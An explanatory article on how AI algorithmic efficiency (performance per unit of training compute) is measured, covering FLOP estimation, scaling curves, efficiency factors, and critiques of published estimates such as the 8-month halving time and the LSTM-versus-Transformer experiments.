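# AI performance per unit of training compute: how it is measured, and why comparisons between labs are hard to verify

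## What performance per unit of training compute means

Performance per unit of training compute measures how well an AI model performs for the amount of computation used to train it. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, which are expensive and subject to US export restrictions. Two developers with the same number of chips can produce models of very different quality because one has better training methods or data. Researchers use the measure to track how fast methods and data improve, to forecast how soon a new capability will become cheap enough for others to copy, and to compare laboratories and countries. Some comparisons put one lab several times ahead of another, while others put the gap at a few tens of percent. Because of the arithmetic behind the measure, public evidence is much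 more likely to show the larger kind of gap.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more.

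OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used all of its parameters to process every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N must be the number of active parameters. Using the total number would overstate the compute, often several times over.

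If a developer publishes neither N nor D, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied this method to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet was trained for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 33% of peak, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The 33% was a guess from experience. If the cards actually reached 50%, the true figure would be about 1.5 times as large.

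Both methods normally cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They leave out earlier experiments and failed attempts, as well as inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer questions.

### Two yardsticks of performance

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting "base model" into something useful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

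Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity. OpenAI puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability on the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. That looks small for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so judging models by the size of the difference in their loss can be misleading.

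Loss has advantages. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposes it as a metric for comparing developers.

Comparing developers this way is harder than tracking one developer over time. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores shift with the tokenizer, the data and the training regimen, all of which vary between model families. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. If one lab's tokenizer produces longer tokens, each prediction covers more text and is harder to get right, so loss per token rises even though the model is no worse at predicting the text.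 Analysts can correct for this by averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens.

Differences in training data are much harder to correct for. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), and a model trained on a lot of similar code will do well on it regardless of its other abilities. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) had the same problem when they trained small models on public datasets from different years. They considered it obvious that loss on a fixed text could not rank models with different training data, so they scored the models on ten benchmarks instead, which gave noisier results.

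A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with checkable answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A capability index combines many benchmarks statistically into one number. These scores reflect both stages of training, and the second can matter a great deal. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

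Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds the same pattern across reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good base models, the capability index still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A lab whose strength is post-training will therefore look ordinary on loss and excellent on benchmarks, without anyone having made a mistake.

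Developers can tailor models to benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, warns that efficiency estimates based on benchmark scores may therefore overstate progress, since some of the gains will not carry over to real work. Epoch AI also finds too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend. So comparisons often use a score that includes the gains from post-training but a compute figure that omits the compute used for it.

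### Why dividing a score by FLOP misleads

With a score and a compute figure in hand, the obvious next step is to divide one by the other. Suppose a developer trains three models by the same recipe, meaning the same architecture, the same kind of data and the same training procedure, and changes only the size of the run. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score | Points per 10^23 FLOP |
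|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^23 | 60% | 60 |
| Medium | 10^24 | 70% | 7 |
| Large | 10^25 | 80% | 0.8 |

The small model is 75 times as efficient as the large one by this ratio, even though both were trained with the same recipe. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in FLOP adds about the same number of points, and large models always look wasteful. Suppose a rival finds a much better recipe and scores 90% with 10^25 FLOP. The rival's ratio is 0.9, which is about 67 times lower than that of the small model trained with the old recipe.

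The 100% ceiling on accuracy also makes gains hard to compare, because a percentage point near the top represents more progress than one lower down. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy as far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts the error rate from 5.01% to 0.01%, while the second cuts it only from 11% to 6%.

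A capability index has no ceiling, but its zero point is set by convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. A model that scores 149 is therefore not "17% more capable" than one that scores 127, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Loss has a different problem because lower is better, so at equal compute a worse model would have a higher ratio of loss to compute.

### The distance between two scaling curves

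Researchers can instead fix a level of performance and compare how much compute each training recipe needs to reach it. The ratio between two amounts of compute is meaningful because FLOP have a true zero.

Performance per unit of training compute can be shown on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, marked in factors of ten, and performance on the vertical axis. Training one recipe at several sizes gives a series of points, and the line through them is that recipe's scaling curve. A better recipe has a curve further to the left because it reaches every level of performance with less compute. The horizontal gap between the two curves is the compute-efficiency factor, which is how many times more training compute the worse recipe needs to reach the same performance.

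The factor follows from two quantities that are easier to observe. Call the gain in performance per tenfold increase in compute β, and assume that it is the same for both recipes, so that the curves are parallel straight lines. Let Δ be the lead of the new recipe over the old one at equal compute. To close that lead, the old recipe needs M times as much compute. Multiplying compute by M raises performance by β × log10(M), and this has to equal Δ. Solving for M gives

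M = 10^(Δ/β)

In the invented table, each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by 10 points, so β = 10. If a new recipe scores 5 points higher than the old one at the same compute, M = 10^(5/10) ≈ 3.2, which means the old recipe would need about 3.2 times the compute to match it. The formula also works for loss over a modest stretch of the curve, if Δ is how much lower the new recipe's loss is and β is the fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute.

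Real models seldom come with equal compute, and then the ratio of the two compute figures enters as well:

M = (old compute ÷ new compute) × 10^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is the difference between the two raw scores. If the old model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 72, and the new one used 2 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 74, then M = 3 × 10^(2/10), or about 4.8. Most of that comes from the compute ratio, and any error in the ratio changes M by the same proportion. If the old model had really used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, M would be 3.2.

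The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the lead that a claimed efficiency advantage implies. With β = 10 and equal compute, a fivefold advantage implies a lead of 7 points, and a 30% advantage implies a lead of only 1.1 points. If two labs test their models under slightly different conditions, the measured lead could easily be wrong by 2 points in either direction. With that error, the fivefold advantage could be anywhere from 3.2-fold to 7.9-fold, but it would still be clear which recipe was better. The 30% advantage could be anything from a deficit of about 20% to a twofold advantage, so it would be impossible to tell which lab was ahead.

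Uncertainty about β leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the size of the gap uncertain. A 7-point lead is equivalent to a factor of 7.5 in compute if a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, and a factor of 3.8 if it adds 12. Estimating β precisely requires several models built by the same recipe at different sizes, and labs rarely publish such a series.

The straight, parallel lines are also an idealisation. Epoch AI applies them to capability indices and says that a straight line makes less sense for raw benchmark percentages. Curves can also have different slopes, and then the factor depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

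In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported that its pretraining recipe matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the matching run used around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. By the figure worked out above, that would be 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, against some 8 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's model. A factor of 50 would survive a large measurement error, but it is less robust to a poor choice of metric. Magic compared a later run, ten times larger, with other base models on perplexity, the metric that differences in training data distort most.

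A plot of performance against time cannot show by what factor training became more compute-efficient. Cotra and Denain fitted a line to the loss of 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The plot shows each model's release date but not its training compute, so a reader cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from better training recipes and how much from bigger runs.

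### The first measurement: matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the idea of fixed performance to image recognition in 2020. They used AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. In the version they trained, the correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels for 79.1% of the images. They asked how much training compute later networks needed to match that accuracy.

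They trained most of the later designs themselves from open-source code. For each one, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data (an "epoch"), and then by the number of epochs it took to match AlexNet. By 2019, the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. It took 22 times fewer epochs, and each epoch used half as many FLOP. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same years, the original rate of Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer hardware, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper.

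Few comparisons since have had such good conditions. The networks were trained on the same photographs and given the same test, and Hernandez and Brown could count most of the FLOP directly. Even so, the 44-fold gain depends on minor choices. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but had already reached 78.8% after 62. If training had stopped there, the target would have been 0.3 points lower and the measured gain would have been 30-fold. A small change to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly the network adjusts itself over the course of training, often changed the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. If such minor choices can change the result this much when the researchers have all the code, a gap of a few tens of percent between two secretive labs is hard to establish from outside evidence.

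The 44-fold figure also covers only final training runs. It excludes the compute used in the automated search through many candidate architectures that produced part of EfficientNet's design.

The rate of improvement varied by task. Matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, took a tenth of the compute after about four years, which is close to the AlexNet pace. In translation between English and French, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperformed a system from three years earlier and used 61 times less compute than that system. Hernandez and Brown had only a handful of such cases and left open whether the rates would hold for AI in general.

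### Catching up and moving the frontier

Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up efficiency, which is how much the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls over time. This matters to anyone who wants to know how soon a capability will spread, and it can be measured because both the old model and the new one exist.

A leading lab instead wants to know how much further its current recipe takes it than an older recipe would have with the same compute. The usual measure is effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the recipe's compute-efficiency factor relative to a stated baseline. A run of 10^24 FLOP with a recipe 3.2 times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the AlexNet work, compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could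 accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest AI training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used by those runs by a 25-fold improvement in efficiency at the AlexNet level. They rightly called this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. The 25-fold figure comes from small networks doing an old task, but the estimate applies it to the largest runs of 2018, which produced systems that could do things no 2012 system could do at any size tried.

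Strictly, effective compute at the frontier depends on what would have happened if someone had scaled up the methods of 2012 until they matched the systems of 2018, an experiment nobody has run. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a vast amount of compute, but dropped the idea because there was no way to observe it. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that data on existing models do not show how GPT-4 would have turned out with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

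Catch-up efficiency can improve faster or slower than frontier efficiency. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These advantages reduce the compute needed to reproduce an old capability, but they don't take a developer past the best existing model. However, the first system to reach a capability may rely on ideas that saved far more compute than any later refinement. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to AlphaGo's level at the board game Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did, or more. Catch-up figures leave out that saving because they cover only improvements made after AlphaGo. For this reason, Hernandez and Brown believed that 44 might strongly understate progress in image recognition.

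One proposal is to use scaling curves to estimate how much compute an old training recipe would need to match current models. Researchers train the old recipe at several smaller sizes, fit a curve, and extend it to the performance of current models. The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape at amounts of compute where nobody has trained the old recipe.

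## The first long-run estimate for language models, and the experiments that reinterpreted it

The first long-run estimate for language models came from a statistical analysis of published test results, because nobody had retrained a decade of language models as Hernandez and Brown had done with image networks. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months. Forecasters still quote that figure, but small experiments published in late 2025 suggest that much of the gain came from training larger models with a few old ideas, and that the gain would have been far smaller if training runs had stayed the same size.

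### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues took results from around 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. The test texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles, both called WikiText, and Penn Treebank, a collection drawn largely from newspapers. The analysis required each model's loss on the test text, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens, and they had all four for 231 models.

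They started from a formula that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

Ho and colleagues then added time to the formula by multiplying N by e^(g × t) and D by e^(h × t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. A model published later therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Effective compute grows at the combined rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years. A halving time of 8 months corresponds to a combined rate of about 1.04, or a 2.8-fold gain each year.

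The March 2024 preprint gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the version Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The second interval is wider, although a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one.

The two headline intervals reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the formula, which differed, for example, in whether each test text got its own constants. The preprint's headline interval comes from their preferred variant alone. In the conference version, they pooled the estimates from a range of variants, which gave a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. (The body of the paper labels this interval 95% and the abstract labels it 90%.) The preferred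 variant's estimate also changed, to 6.1 months with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. So most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about which formula is right.

These differences in halving time compound over nine years. At 7.5 months per halving, the period from 2014 to 2023 contains 14.4 halvings, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold, the figure Ho and colleagues quote. At 6.1 months the gain would be more than 200,000-fold, and at 22.5 months it would be 28-fold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the fastest rates in their interval. They also pointed out that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation.

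The formula also assumes that progress moves the scaling curve sideways without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues tested variants in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the loss of models left out of the fit almost as well as their preferred formula did. They therefore could not determine from their data whether progress had shifted the curve or changed its slope. The two effects were hard to separate because newer models were usually also larger.

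### Labs that differ on the same date

The formula gives every model published on a given date the same quality of training. Whitfill objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that, taken literally, this means Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI in the same year. The note is about Ho and colleagues' paper, but Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every attempt to infer progress from published models.

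Labs choose how much to spend on training after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, and this can bias the regression. If labs with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes gains from the methods to the data and understates progress. If they use less data because they can outperform competitors without it, the regression underestimates the value of data and overstates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

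The largest possible error described in the note is a ninefold overestimate of the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues' regression calculates this rate by dividing the yearly improvement in loss by the exponent on data. The regression puts that exponent at around 0.04, while controlled experiments that hold the training recipe fixed put it at around 0.37. Using the higher value would cut the rate by a factor of about nine. Because the rate compounds, a gain of 22,000-fold over nine years would shrink to about 3-fold.

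Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason is that Ho and colleagues generally left the floor E out of their fits. Leaving it out makes loss seem to respond more weakly to data, but it also makes the yearly improvement look smaller, so the ratio between them can stay about the same. Ho and colleagues found that including E did not change their halving times. The factor of nine is therefore better treated as a warning about how wrong such a regression could be than as a correction to it.

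Ho accepted much of the criticism, calling the assumption of equal labs "clearly false" and the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter. Ho still believes that progress is several-fold a year, partly because different methods of estimation agree on it. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because the estimates Ho compares all rely on data about existing models, and Whitfill's objection applies to all such estimates.

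### Retraining the old designs

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each design gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs from scratch on the same web text, with the same tokenizer. The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard choice for language until the Transformer displaced it after 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward.

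The Transformers had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. Gundlach and colleagues also built what they call a Retro Transformer by undoing four later refinements to the modern one. Three of these refinements changed the network itself, including how it represents word order, and the fourth changed the learning-rate schedule.

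At the smallest scale, the LSTM needed 4.7 times as much compute as the Retro Transformer and 6.3 times as much as the modern Transformer. The four refinements together therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.3. Multiplying their separately measured gains would have given 3.5, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), so the refinements evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances from the literature for changes they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold.

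More of the gain appeared at higher compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (A revision of November 2026 gives 7.9 and 29.) The Transformer's scaling curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its lead grows with scale. The modern and Retro Transformers had nearly the same slope, as did Transformers trained with two different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters.

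Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the value of a second change also depends on scale. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, a study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, the DeepMind group found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that switching from the 2020 recommendation to the 2022 one saves only about 20% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP, but reduces it by a factor of about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

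The original paper extended the LSTM and Transformer curves to roughly 10^23 FLOP, the level that Epoch AI's trendline for notable AI models reaches in 2024–2025. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM was 21,400-fold. The move to the Transformer contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10. Because gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for 91% of the total.

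Gundlach and colleagues originally estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold for the period that Ho and colleagues had studied, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain. They kept that figure in the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference held in 2026. The November 2026 revision lowers it to 3,360-fold, and the same two changes still account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. This raises the unexplained part from about 3-fold to about 6.5-fold. Better data, which the experiments did not test, could account for some of it.

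Forethought, a research organisation, used the original figures to estimate what would have happened if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the switch to the Transformer.

### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

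The experiments show that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute at small scales. The biggest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the headline totals rely on extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude, and the size of the lead at 10^23 FLOP is not established. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and adds that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

In the November 2026 revision, Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is by holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction. The total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical error on each fitted slope is far smaller than this 25% variation, but it covers only scatter around the line, not the possibility that the LSTM could have been trained better.

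That is a real worry, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could reduce the gap or change the slopes. They lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. If the largest LSTMs were further from their best settings than the smallest ones, the measured slope would be too shallow and the extrapolated gain too large.

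Other omissions have the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant 2-fold gain. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculated from another group's experiments that the gain was 3-fold when one parameter in 8 was active and 6-fold when one in 32 was. These larger gains appear only if the sparse model also gets several times more training tokens per active parameter. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Although their estimates differ, both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

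An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Gundlach result as conclusive proof that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong model. That seems right about the shape of the relationship in the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers, but nobody yet knows how much of the progress at the frontier depended on scale. Capability scores have not helped so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not test for scale dependence because its starting models covered too narrow a range of compute.

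The earlier regression would have missed most of the effect anyway, because its formula gave Transformers and older designs the same exponents. Ho and colleagues separately estimated the Transformer's advantage at 8.4-fold for a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 9.6-fold for 10^25, so a thousandfold increase in compute barely changed the estimate. They also tried fitting the older designs alone, but with half the data gone, the interval on the halving time ran from negative to positive values.

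### The argument over what the 8 months measured

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, argues that the 8-month figure is mostly an artefact of the method. He gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Everyone switches to the Transformer in 2018, and after that developers only build bigger ones. Byrnes argues that Ho and colleagues' method would report a further 10-fold algorithmic gain between 2018 and 2025, although nobody had improved an algorithm in those years.

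Byrnes estimates that real improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself, come to perhaps 10-fold, or about 30% a year. In the first version of the post, Byrnes guessed 3-fold to 5-fold beyond the Transformer and Chinchilla, but raised the number after commenters listed techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Many of these came from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One commenter credited a single new optimiser, Muon, with a 2-fold gain. One of the Gundlach paper's authors replied that these techniques were outside its scope, which was to explain progress only up to mid-2023. That explains the omissions, but it also makes the paper poor evidence for Byrnes's claim about progress after that date.

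Another commenter doubted that the regression would produce the error Byrnes describes. After 2018 the data include many Transformers of different sizes and dates, so the regression should show whether later ones were no better than earlier ones at the same compute. The commenter conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the result is very noisy. Byrnes replied that the complaint was about how easily people misunderstand the number, and that Ho and colleagues had followed their procedure correctly.

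The commenter's point is reasonable for data consisting only of Transformers, but more than half of the models in Ho and colleagues' sample used older designs, mostly LSTMs and their relatives. A regression that fits one slope to both groups can attribute a widening gap between them to the passage of time. Nobody in the exchange refitted the data with separate slopes, so it is unknown how much of the 8-month figure comes from this.

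The most useful exchange for comparing labs was about scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a short passage. Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, matched the score of the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. A critic cited this as evidence of a large gain with no obvious algorithmic cause. Byrnes thought better data was at least as likely an explanation, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books.

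Neither of them could show which it was. But the older model was about 10 times as efficient, and a formula in which efficiency improves steadily with the date can't account for that. Gopher is an example of the differences between labs that Whitfill had in mind.

Byrnes also tried a direct check with nanochat, a small open-source project. Seven years after OpenAI's GPT-2, nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from using the chips better and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data would reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40-fold. At that rate, the FLOP needed halved every 16 months, about half the speed that Ho and colleagues found. The split is a guess, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that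 a fall in dollar cost can overstate the gain in compute efficiency.

### One pair of curves, many efficiency factors

The formula given earlier for the compute-efficiency factor, M = 10^(Δ/β), assumed parallel scaling curves. The lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted in their revision show what happens without that assumption. They set the floor E at 1.9 and described the rest of the loss as follows, where C is training compute in FLOP:

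Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

On the first line, a Transformer trained with 10^20 FLOP has a loss 1.19 above the floor. On the second line, an LSTM needs about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP to reach the same loss, or about 540 times as much compute. The ratio is different if the comparison starts from an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP. Its loss is 1.81 above the floor, and a Transformer reaches that loss with about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, which makes the Transformer about 94 times as efficient.

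| Compute budget (FLOP) | Transformer's advantage if the Transformer has this budget | Transformer's advantage if the LSTM has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 91 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 540 | 94 |
| 10^23 | 7,900 | 650 |

The advantage depends on the scale and on which of the two models has the stated budget, because the lines have different slopes. If they were parallel, every entry in the table would be the same. At 10^23 FLOP, switching which model has that budget changes the answer 12-fold. Nobody has tested the extrapolations in the lower rows, but the advantage would vary in the same way for any two lines with different slopes. If these two lines are extended to smaller budgets, they cross near 10^13 FLOP, below which the LSTM would be more efficient.

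Two current labs are unlikely to differ as much as an LSTM and a Transformer do, but even a small difference in slope matters. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat that difference as minimal, but it widens the efficiency gap between the two by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. If one lab's recipe were 30% more efficient than a rival's at 10^16 FLOP and had the steeper slope by this much, it would be about 2.7 times as efficient at 10^23 FLOP. If the rival had the steeper slope instead, the first lab would be about 40% less efficient at 10^23 FLOP.

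Reported rates of progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built by the same recipe. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because their assumed advantage over the ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold. Two labs could therefore publish very different rates of improvement for identical models without either making an arithmetic error.

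## Estimates from benchmark scores of models released since 2023

Ho and colleagues' regression covered models only up to 2023 and measured only how well they predict text. To cover the reasoning models released since then, analysts have mostly used benchmark scores. One such analysis from December 2025 estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, while another from the same month estimated 16-fold to 60-fold. Both results depend heavily on a few models.

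### Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark stops being informative once leading models get nearly everything right, which often happens within a year or two. Models released a few years apart have therefore often taken different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with this by adapting a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams:

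score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The researchers estimated all of these together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

Suppose an old model scored 80% on an easy test and a new model scored 60% on a hard one. A third model scored 95% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the formula puts the third model 1.56 units above the old one and the new model 1.79 units above the third. The new model is therefore 3.35 units above the old one, although they never took the same test.

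The units are arbitrary, so the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same formula, fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Some benchmarks separate models on this scale much better than others. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A rise from 140 to 150 on the index raises a model's expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

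A single score can also obscure differences in what models do well. Claude models tended to beat the formula's predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and to fall short on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more coding tests would therefore raise Anthropic's scores relative to Google's without any change to the models.

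### From ability to compute

Ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so the Rosetta Stone paper uses the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute in FLOP, k is the slope of the line, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Multiplying k by 2.3 gives β, the gain per tenfold increase in compute, so the efficiency factor is again M = 10^(Δ/β).

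To estimate k, the researchers needed models that shared a recipe but differed in size. They had three such families with four models each, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models. Among models that were the most capable when released, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6-fold.

The answer changes a great deal with the family that supplies the slope:

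| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

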